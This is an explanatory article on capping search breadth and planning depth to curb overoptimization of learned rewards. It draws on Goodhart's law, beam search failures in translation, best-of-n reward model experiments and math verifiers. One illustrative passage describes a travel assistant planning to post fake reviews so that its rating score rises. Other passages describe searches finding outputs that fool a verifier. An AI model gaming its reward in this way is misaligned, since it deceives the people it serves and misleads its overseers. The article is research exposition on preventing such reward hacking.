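# Capping search breadth and planning depth to limit overoptimization of learned rewards

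## What does it mean to cap an AI system's search?

In artificial intelligence, search means producing several possible outputs or courses of action, scoring each one, and keeping the one that scores highest. A chess program searches when it looks through lines of play, and so does a system in which a language model writes sixteen answers to a question and a second model picks the one it rates best. A search cap is a fixed limit on how many candidates the system considers or how many steps ahead it looks. Engineers mostly set such limits to save computing time. Some AI safety researchers also want them because the score only approximates what people want, and a hard enough search tends to find options that score well but aren't what people want.

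Suppose a software assistant chooses restaurants for a traveller who wants good dinners. It can't measure the quality of a dinner in advance, so it goes by the average rating on a review site. The quality of the dinner is the *true reward*, and the rating is the *proxy reward*, a score that a program can compute and use to choose between options. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer.

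Before using any ratings, the assistant needs a way to come up with restaurants. Suppose it picks at random among the places within walking distance that she can afford. This way of generating candidates is the *base policy*. For a language model, the base policy is usually the model itself, answering once with no selection afterwards.

*Breadth* is the number of candidates that the assistant compares. The simplest broad search is best-of-n, which draws n independent candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Depth*, or the planning horizon, is the number of future steps that the assistant considers when choosing the next one. With a depth of one it picks only tonight's restaurant, while with a depth of seven it plans the week and may choose cheap noodles on Monday and Tuesday to afford a tasting menu on Saturday. But planning ahead can also lead to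 a much worse plan, such as spending Monday evening posting fake positive reviews of the bad café next to the hotel, then eating there from Wednesday on and scoring five stars each night. A planner with a depth of one never posts the fake reviews because they don't raise Monday's score.

### The winner's curse

A score that is accurate on average can still mislead when someone uses it to choose. Suppose each restaurant's rating equals its true quality plus a random error, and the errors average zero. Restaurants with lucky errors will be overrepresented at the top of the list, so the top-rated one will on average be worse than its rating. This is the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of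 one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

The gap between the chosen option's estimated and true value narrows when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen because it is better. The gap narrows less than the original paper claimed, however. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error and reports that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22. The shortfall nearly vanishes, at 0.07, only when they are three standard deviations apart.

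The more candidates a system searches, the further its chosen option tends to fall short of its estimated value. According to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, this shortfall is about two standard deviations with thirty equally good options. The same calculation gives 3.2 for a thousand.

The traveller's assistant can still find her better dinners by comparing more restaurants, even when the ratings are imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Expected true reward then rises linearly with the proxy, with a slope equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. If restaurant quality varies as much as the errors in the ratings, each extra point of rating means half a point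 of extra quality on average. The top-rated restaurant will tend to be a little worse than its rating suggests, but it is still the best choice, and comparing more restaurants still improves her dinners on average. Under these assumptions, capping the number compared would give her worse dinners on average, and its only benefit would be that they fell less short of their ratings.

A better way to avoid being surprised when the chosen option falls short of its rating is to adjust each rating towards what is typical before believing it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this Bayesian correction removes the predictable disappointment, though it often leaves the choice itself no better and relies on a prior that someone has good reason to trust.

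### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A different kind of failure might justify a cap: *overoptimization*, in which further selection raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In experiments where a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, Gao and colleagues observed the true reward rise and then fall, so simple independent noise cannot fully explain their results.

These failures are usually grouped under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. *Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse again, because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its error. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike the ordinary ones in which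 the proxy tracked the goal, as when the only restaurants with a perfect 5.0 rating have two reviews. In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts to raise the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, such as an owner who gives a free dessert to everyone who leaves five stars but doesn't improve the cooking. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the choice of proxy, such as a restaurant that buys reviews because tourists sort by rating.

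Demski and Garrabrant's most important claim for search caps is that the four effects start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a small enough search would run into only the mildest problems. The claim is informal and they offer no measurements to support it, but at least part of it has a plausible mechanism, since a short search seldom finds strange cases when they are rare.

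According to the same passage, extremal failure may come with little or no warning, because a proxy can work perfectly well in a weak search and then fail when a stronger one enters a different domain. Someone who likes the dinners the assistant picks from ten restaurants has learned little about what it would pick from a thousand.

Search breadth and planning depth also expose a system to different variants of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal effects need only selection, whereas the causal effect needs an intervention. Drawing a hundred restaurants and choosing one does not change any rating, but the plan with the flattering reviews does. That plan is useful only to a planner that looks several steps ahead and acts in the world.

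Whether heavy selection on a proxy is useless or harmful depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure does nothing for the goal and strong when it damages the goal, and they show that the tail of the error distribution determines which one applies. If enormous errors are common, a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from real quality.

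### Measuring how far selection has gone

To compare a cap on candidates with other restraints, researchers need a measure of how far selection has moved a system from its base policy. The standard measure is *KL divergence*. An output's density ratio is how many times likelier the output is after selection than under the base policy. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the system returns after selection. It is measured in nats, and zero means that selection has changed nothing.

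Suppose the city has a hundred affordable restaurants and the base policy is equally likely to pick any of them. A rule that picks at random among the ten best-rated makes each of them ten times as likely, a difference of 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of ten) from the base policy. A rule that always picks the top-rated restaurant differs by 4.6 nats.

In best-of-n sampling, capping the number of candidates also caps KL divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares ways of optimizing against an imperfect scorer, gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, and Gao and colleagues use the same expression to compute the divergence. The bound grows slowly, with each additional nat taking nearly three times as many candidates. The table lists this bound alongside the winner's curse and the chance of drawing a rare output, all calculated for independent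 draws.

| Candidates compared | Average excess of the winner's score over its true value, if all are equally good (in standard deviations of the error) | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | Chance that the candidates include a one-in-1,000 fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 63% |

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy, but not in which direction. Wahi's example of a harmless proxy is one that equals the true reward plus a constant. Because it ranks everything correctly, any amount of selection on it will not lower the expected true reward. With a flawed proxy, however, even a small move can be enough to concentrate a system on an exploit that was already close to its ordinary behaviour.

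### Mildness, and whether a cap delivers it

The aim of capping search is *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes. The *Mild optimization* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, explains the idea with a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. It doesn't fill galaxies with pink cars to be surer that it has succeeded, or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

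Giving a system a modest goal isn't enough to limit how hard it optimizes, Arbital argues. Suppose the system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so further pink cars add nothing. In an uncertain world, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, so the system has reason to go to absurd lengths. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits a mild solution but doesn't rule out an extreme one, which would also meet the threshold. Arbital calls for a stable mildness parameter, a setting for how hard the system tries that it would not get around by, for instance, building a second, less restrained optimizer.

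A search budget seems an obvious way to try to make an AI system's choices less extreme. It is a whole number that an engineer can write into the program and enforce without knowing where the proxy goes wrong. The other well-known proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution.

The case for using a cap to control how mildly a system optimizes rests on a guess that reward hacking, meaning high scores by unintended means, is harder to find than the intended behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, sets out the hope that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure. For planning depth, *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents to optimize over short horizons while an overseer judges the longer-term merits of each step, describes the horizon as a dial for trading safety against performance.

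A competing view is that a cap only makes the system weaker. The DeepMind agenda also raises this objection, because a uniform limit on optimization restricts planning in general. A cap that stops the traveller's assistant from using fake reviews also stops it from saving up for Saturday.

Whether a cap on breadth helps depends largely on whether the exploit or the excellent result is rarer under the base policy. Suppose one restaurant in fifty is superb and one in a thousand has bought a perfect rating. A hundred draws will include a superb restaurant 87% of the time and a fraudulent one only about 10% of the time, so a cap of a hundred works well. If the two frequencies are swapped, keeping the chance of a fraud below 10% means stopping at five draws. Five draws will include a superb restaurant only about once in two hundred tries, so no cap on breadth can help much in that case.

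*MONA* concedes in an appendix that the link between a longer planning horizon and higher reward is hard to make precise, and that reward does not rise steadily with the horizon in some environments. Planning over the whole period always does at least as well as planning over part of it, but between the shortest and longest horizons, reward can fall as well as rise. For example, if the assistant plans two dinners ahead, it might skimp on Monday to pay the deposit on an expensive Tuesday dinner, whose bill then uses up the money for the rest of the week. It would never have paid the deposit if it had planned only one dinner ahead, and it would have foreseen the bill if it had planned all seven.

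## Why did wider beam search make machine translation worse?

By 2017, machine translation researchers had noticed that searching harder often produced worse translations. Their neural networks wrote a translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gave every token in its vocabulary a probability that depended on the source sentence and the tokens already written. A special token, the end marker, finished the translation. The probability of a whole translation was the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the search usually aimed to find the most probable translation. The model's probability was therefore a proxy reward for the true reward, translation quality.

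Researchers mostly measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. BLEU is also a rough stand-in for quality. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) gives an example of a good French translation that scored badly because it used a synonym of a different grammatical gender, which changed the endings of the words around it. Still, most failures in this section are severe, such as blank output, and BLEU is good enough to catch those.

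### How beam search works

A translation system can't check every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). Beam search instead builds translations from left to right and keeps only the k most likely partial outputs at each step. The beam width, k, caps the breadth of the search.

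Suppose a system translates the French sentence "Il pleut encore" ("It is still raining") with a beam of two. For the first word, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.50, "Rain" 0.20 and the end marker 0.12. Choosing the end marker here would produce a blank translation. The system keeps "It" and "Rain", extends each by every possible next word, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the two best results, which both begin with "It". It stops when the most likely output on its list is finished.

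| Step | Outputs kept with a beam of two | Outputs kept with a beam of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It (0.50); Rain (0.20) | It (0.50); Rain (0.20); blank, finished (0.12) |
| 2 | It is (0.30); It keeps (0.15) | It is (0.30); It keeps (0.15); blank, finished (0.12) |
| 3 | It is still (0.15); It keeps raining (0.135) | It is still (0.15); It keeps raining (0.135); blank, finished (0.12) |
| 4 | It keeps raining, finished (0.108); It is still raining (0.09) | Blank, finished (0.12); It keeps raining, finished (0.108); It is still raining (0.09) |

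The beam of two returns "It keeps raining", which is likelier than "It is still raining", the translation that greedy search (a beam of one) returns with a probability of 0.081. The beam of three returns an empty translation, which is likelier still. It keeps the empty translation after the first step, and from then on that translation's probability stays at 0.12 while the probabilities of the other candidates fall with each added word.

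A decent model would give a blank translation less than a 12% chance, but the blank can still be more probable than a full translation because real sentences are longer. If each token in a thirty-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about one in 44,000, so a blank with a probability of one in 10,000 would score higher.

### Quality as beams widened

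Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) note in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* that older statistical translation systems benefited from beams of 100 to 500, while most neural systems used five or fewer. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that in almost every case translations got worse beyond some best beam width. That width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

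The drop in BLEU score with wider beams varied a lot between papers. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported a small drop. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019), scores fell by several points at a width of 250. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (Shaham and Levy, 2021), they collapsed at a width of 320. The table gives the scores, with beam widths in brackets.

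| Study and task | Beam of one | Best score | Widest beam tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britz and colleagues, English to German | 20.66 | 21.60 (5) | 21.10 (100) |
| Cohen and Beck, English to German | 25.27 | 26.11 (5) | 21.38 (250) |
| Cohen and Beck, English to French | 40.15 | 40.83 (5) | 35.03 (250) |
| Shaham and Levy, English to French | 40.3 | 40.8 (3 and 4) | 11.8 (320) |
| Shaham and Levy, German to English, one character at a time | 33.3 | 33.6 (2 to 4) | 5.3 (320) |

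The first row is weak evidence by itself, since the drop of half a point is not much bigger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 0.3). The drops in the other rows are hard to attribute to chance. Searching improved the score by less than one point at best in every row, and in every row but the first, the loss at the widest beam was several times larger than that gain. The cap also didn't need to be precise, since any width from 2 to 20 scored within about half a point of the best in Shaham and Levy's tests.

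Stahlberg and Byrne removed the cap altogether. Adding a token can only lower an output's probability, so once their exact search has found one finished translation, it can discard every partial output that is already less likely. It continues until there is nothing left to check. This is too slow for practical use, but it always finds the most likely output.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard model that translates into German. It scored 2.1 BLEU, while a beam of ten scored 30.3. The model's most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than forty tokens. The beam of ten did better because it often failed to find the most likely output, missing it on 57.7% of sentences. Even a beam of 100, with ten times the computation, missed it on 53.6%. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the standard system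 needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", and call this highly unsatisfactory.

### Why the likeliest output was often a bad one

Wider beams made translations worse mainly by making them shorter. Yang and colleagues explain that a wider beam keeps more candidates, so one with an early end marker is more likely to be among them. Shorter candidates then tend to have higher probabilities than other finished ones because fewer numbers below one are multiplied together. In their Chinese-to-English system, even a beam of five produced translations only 87% as long as the references, and at that length BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score by about 14%. Short output is a real loss of quality as well as a quirk of BLEU, since a translation three-quarters as long as it should be must have left something out.

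Banning blank translations doesn't help much, because the bias toward short translations remains. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, exact search still returned a cluster of translations only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

Another cause was dirty training data. Ott and colleagues found that in two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training translations were mostly copied from the source sentence. Their English-to-French model reproduced this error more often as the beam widened. Copies made up 2.6% of its outputs with a beam of one, 2.9% with five, 3.2% with ten and 3.5% with twenty.

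*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* tested whether the copies caused the damage by replacing some of the translations in a clean dataset with copies of the source sentences. When copies made up 1% of the training data, a beam of twenty lost 3.3 BLEU points. At 10%, every beam width above one lost more than half its score.

Wider beams favor copies of the source sentence for much the same reason they favor empty translations. A French translation is unlikely to start with the first word of the English source, so a narrow beam drops that option. A wider beam can keep it, and once a few words have been copied, the model gives a probability close to 1 to copying each next word. The copy then overtakes real translations, which lose probability at every word because the model divides it among several reasonable options.

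Cohen and Beck developed this into a general explanation. Whenever a search picked a token other than the most likely one, they measured how much less likely the chosen token was. Wider beams produced more of these departures early in the sentence, and large early departures were associated with bad translations. With a beam of five, 386 English-to-German translations started with a different word from the greedy translation. Of these, 200 were better than the greedy translation and 169 were worse, but as the beam widened further, most of the additional early departures made the translation worse. The same pattern appeared in news summarization and image captioning.

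The way translation models are trained may also make these odd openings harmful. A model learns by continuing human-written text, so it isn't trained to continue text containing its own mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift* (2020) links it to the fall in quality at large beam widths.

Yang and colleagues found the copying explanation unsatisfactory because the copies turn up only in European-language datasets, while the curse appears elsewhere too. That's a fair objection to copying as the full explanation, but Ott and colleagues claimed only that it was at least part of it. They also have evidence that the bias toward short outputs doesn't fully explain the curse. They drew up to 10,000 independent translations per sentence from their model and picked the most likely one. The BLEU score eventually fell as the number of draws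 rose, although the translations got only slightly shorter. This is best-of-n sampling with the model's own probability as the proxy, so the problem doesn't depend on how beam search prunes.

### Repairing the score

If the proxy is at fault, correcting it should make wide beams safe again. The most common correction is length normalization, which divides a translation's log-probability by its length, so the system compares averages per word instead of totals. In Shaham and Levy's English-to-French tests, this cut the loss between the best width and a width of 320 from 29 points to 2.8. Their character-by-character system no longer got worse with width, staying at 34.2 from a beam of 10 to one of 320. Koehn and Knowles got more mixed results. Normalization raised the best score in five of eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them, but quality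 still dropped at wider beams.

Changing the score also changes when the search should stop. With plain probabilities, the search can safely stop as soon as its top candidate is finished, because no other candidate can overtake it. Under length normalization, an unfinished candidate can still improve its average by adding likely words. Yang and colleagues derived a rule that stops only once no remaining candidate could win, and changing only the stopping rule improved length normalization by about 0.9 BLEU points.

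A further method, BP-Norm, uses a small network to predict the translation's length from the source sentence. The score then combines the average log-probability per word with a penalty for falling short of that length. BP-Norm scored 35.84 with beams of about 15 and 36.22 with beams of about 40, compared with 32.88 for the uncorrected system with a beam of five. Quality was still rising with width, as people had originally expected. But this was one small model on one language pair, and a width of 40 is well short of the widths where the worst collapses happened.

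Ott and colleagues filtered suspicious sentence pairs out of the training set and made the search discard any finished output that overlapped the source by half or more. Either step alone removed most of the quality loss from wider beams, and using both gave the best result, half a point above the original system.

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search shows how much the cap's value depended on a flaw in the score. They compared methods on the 48% of their test sentences for which every search finished in reasonable time. A beam of ten scored 37.0 and unlimited search scored 27.2. Length normalization raised unlimited search to 36.4. Requiring its translations to be as long as the beam's raised it to 37.0, the same as the beam, which suggests that a beam of ten was already wide enough at that length.

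A tight enough cap on how unlikely each token can be can also largely prevent the drop in quality, even when the search is wide or unlimited. Cohen and Beck kept wide beams but ruled out any token that was too much less likely than the best available one, or too far down the ranking. They tuned the limit on held-out data, and the drop in quality disappeared. Shaham and Levy restricted exact search to the most likely next tokens, up to a fixed share of the total probability. It scored 40.6 with a share of 0.5 or 0.6, close to the best beam, but only 27.8 with a share of 0.9.

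### The case for calling narrow beams a blessing

*If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) suggests that the "beam search curse" should perhaps be seen as a blessing. It argues that a narrow beam succeeds because it favours a kind of sentence that people happen to like.

Their argument uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high when a word is unexpected. They ask what score beam search would be maximizing if it were an exact search, and find one. For a beam of one, it is the log-probability of the output minus a penalty:

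log p(y | x) − λ · Σₜ (uₜ − mₜ)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of the word chosen at step t, mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ goes to infinity, the best-scoring output is the one greedy search returns. A similar formula over sets of outputs gives full beam search. Both results are proved.

A more speculative explanation for why the penalty helps comes from a hypothesis in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence. For example, people often keep the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for", which signals that a clause is coming and makes the next word less surprising. A blank translation is about as uneven as an output can be, because all its surprisal is in one token. Meister and colleagues found that translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores, and that adding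 the penalty to exact search brought its quality close to that of a good beam search. In one comparison, plain beam search's BLEU score fell from 36.42 with a beam of five to 14.66 with a beam of 500, while all the alternative scoring methods stayed above 35.

Evenness may not be the reason, though. Length normalization, one of those alternatives, avoided most of the drop in quality without directly rewarding evenness. Meister and colleagues consider length normalization a patch.

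The proof matters more for search caps than the psychology does, because narrowing a beam changes which outputs can win by penalizing unlikely early steps. Limiting the number of independent samples doesn't have this effect. The difference showed up in Ott and colleagues' data, where outputs from beam search had higher BLEU scores than sampled outputs with the same probability. Capping best-of-n at five therefore shouldn't be expected to bring all the benefits of a beam of five.

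### Goodhart's law or a bad model?

Stahlberg and Byrne call the blank translations a *model error*, meaning that the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. If that is the whole explanation, wider beams did worse only because the models of 2018 weren't very good, and some evidence supports this. In the same tests, a larger and better-tuned model rated the blank translation highest for 25.8% of sentences, half as many as the standard model. Ott and colleagues also found that their models spread probability over too many sentences, which leaves too little for each good translation.

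But Ott and colleagues also describe a problem that a better model wouldn't fix. Suppose 2% of the translations in the data are copies of the source, and the other 98% are split evenly among a hundred good wordings. Each good wording then has a probability of 0.98%, so a model that matched the data perfectly would rate the copy as the most likely output. Sampling from that model would give a good translation 98% of the time, but searching for its most likely output would give the copy every time.

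The model in that example is fine, and the mistake is treating the probability of one exact string as a measure of quality. That works tolerably for ordinary outputs but fails for the most probable ones. This is Goodhart's law proper, and it is closest to the extremal variant of the four that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Regressional error alone wouldn't explain it, since under simple independent noise more selection keeps improving the true reward. The causal and adversarial variants don't fit either, because nothing acted on the world or tried to fool the score.

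Real systems had both problems at once, and a cap on breadth happened to help with both. The cap worked because the bad outputs all began with an unlikely step, while good translations began with likely steps and so turned up early in the search. A narrow beam would not exclude errors that a proxy scores highly if they began with ordinary-looking steps.

### After likelihood search

For open-ended writing, developers largely stopped searching for the most likely output. A common replacement is nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Shaham and Levy describe nucleus sampling as useful for tasks that call for variety, and beam search as better suited to tasks like translation, where the input largely determines the output. Other systems kept beam search but ranked partial outputs with a verifier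 instead of by probability.

Many translation researchers began sampling a large number of candidates and choosing between them with a learned quality metric, a network trained to predict human ratings. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, chose the candidate that such a metric rated most similar, on average, to all the others. Human raters preferred these translations to those from beam search, even though the model gave them much lower probabilities.

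A learned metric is also a proxy, and selecting on it can exploit its errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that learned metrics overrate translations selected with a learned metric, compared with human raters, even when a different metric is used for evaluation. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the same kind of selection to look for blind spots in COMET, a widely used metric, and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. These results look more like the winner's curse than the beam search curse, because the gain is real but the metric exaggerates it. But heavier selection on COMET could favour fluent sentences that contain wrong numbers.

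## What happens to true quality as best-of-n draws more samples?

In machine translation, a wider search can find outputs that score better but are worse. Best-of-n sampling makes this problem easier to study, because its candidates are independent and it has only one setting, n. The method has a language model write n answers to a prompt and returns the one that the proxy, usually a reward model, scores highest. Each answer takes as much computation as an ordinary reply, so best-of-64 takes about 64 times as much. The extra computation can be worthwhile. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the example of WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of web browsing. Keeping the best of 4 answers made people significantly more likely to prefer its output. Keeping the best of 64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to score higher,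 though perhaps partly because WebGPT could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

### What n draws do to the output

Let u be the share of the base policy's answers whose proxy reward is no higher than a given answer's, so an answer with u = 0.99 is at the 99th percentile. If no two answers tie, u for a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout.

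The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

n · uⁿ⁻¹

Since the base density is 1, this is also the density ratio at rank u. The top-ranked answer becomes n times more likely, the largest increase for any answer. Answers in the middle become very rare. With n = 16, an answer of median rank is about 2,000 times less likely to be returned than before selection.

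To get the KL divergence, average the logarithm of the density ratio over the winners. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n under the winner's density, so:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the winner under the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9 |
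| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes sixty times the computation but adds about four nats, so OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers used to treat as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples are drawn, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which doubles that answer's probability and gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000.

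The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, so the same answer is rarely drawn twice. Paragraph-length replies usually meet this condition, unlike one-word replies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models and to other divergence measures.

The winner's expected true reward is the average true reward at each rank u, weighted by the winner's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, almost all of this weight moves into roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. More draws therefore lower the true reward only if answers at the very top are worse, on average, than answers a little further down.

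For example, let an answer's true reward equal its rank u, except that the top 0.1% of answers are exploits with a true reward of zero. The selected answer's average true reward is 0.50 with one draw, 0.90 with ten and 0.94 with thirty. It falls to 0.89 with a hundred draws and 0.37 with a thousand, because a thousand draws usually include an exploit.

### The gold reward model experiment

Testing whether real reward models behave like this takes a very large number of judgements about true quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the true reward.

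Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy, with a 1.2-billion-parameter language model as the base policy, and recorded the gold score of the winning answers, averaged over many prompts.

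One large pool of answers was enough to estimate the average gold score at every smaller n, without a separate experiment for each. Each answer's gold score was weighted by its chance of winning a random subset of n answers from the pool.

The gold score rose and then fell as n grew. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the curve for every proxy:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how quickly selection improves the gold score at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement declines. The curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

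Because d grows slowly with n, true quality falls only gradually after its peak as n increases. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation with about 150 draws. At 60,000 draws, which take 400 times the computation, two-thirds of that gain remains.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on data that went up to n = 1,000. They then collected new data up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted it well. This is the best evidence for the formula, since many formulas can fit a single hump after the fact. However, the test extended the range of d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself, which rose with d in a slightly curved line.

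With larger proxies, the gold score reached a higher peak, and α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

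Policy size had less effect on overoptimization than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from selection. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost identical. The same cap on n would therefore have suited both policies. This suggests that developers may be able to keep a cap when they upgrade the model, but the evidence covers only two policy sizes.

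### Which errors bend the curve

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart effect. They connect α with regressional Goodhart, in which some of the selection is for noise in the proxy. This shrinks the gains in true quality without reversing them. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so the amount by which its slope exceeds α measures how much of the selection is for noise.

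Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The model would then score longer answers higher, and heavy selection on its scores would pick answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer improves quality. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign that they were more robust to unfamiliar answers.

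Causal Goodhart would be hard to distinguish from regressional Goodhart in this experiment. Long answers may score well only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, selecting for length gives longer answers that are no more informative.

This division is a reasonable interpretation, but a curve with two coefficients can't confirm it. One could test it by adding comparisons between very high-scoring answers to the proxy's training data. If β comes from unfamiliar answers, it should shrink while α stays about the same. Gao and colleagues assume something close to this when they calculate the benefit of collecting new human feedback during reinforcement learning. In their calculation, splitting training into k rounds with a new reward model each time raises the final gold score in proportion to log k, entirely by reducing the damage from β.

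### Maths problems with an answer key

A year earlier, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) saw a similar rise and fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using a true reward that didn't depend on a gold model. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems with known answers, and counted how many their system got right.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" describes a system with two models. The generator, a language model trained to write solutions, produced 100 solutions to each training problem, and each was labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the system drew many solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. Choosing from 100 solutions, a system with a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly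 outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest that more search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". But they trained the generator before the verifier existed, so the generator could not have learned to fool it. Among Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law, this failure is therefore extremal rather than adversarial.

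Two details of the experiment fit that reading. The verifier learned from 100 solutions to each problem, so its examples for a problem would usually not include a mistake that turns up once in a thousand attempts. Also, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because verifiers may rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work carefully.

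"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" generally used only 100 solutions per problem, mainly to save computation. This captured most of the benefit and was well below the number at which accuracy fell.

Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved results. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about thirty. Voting probably helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while incorrect solutions that the verifier ranks highly can reach many different answers.

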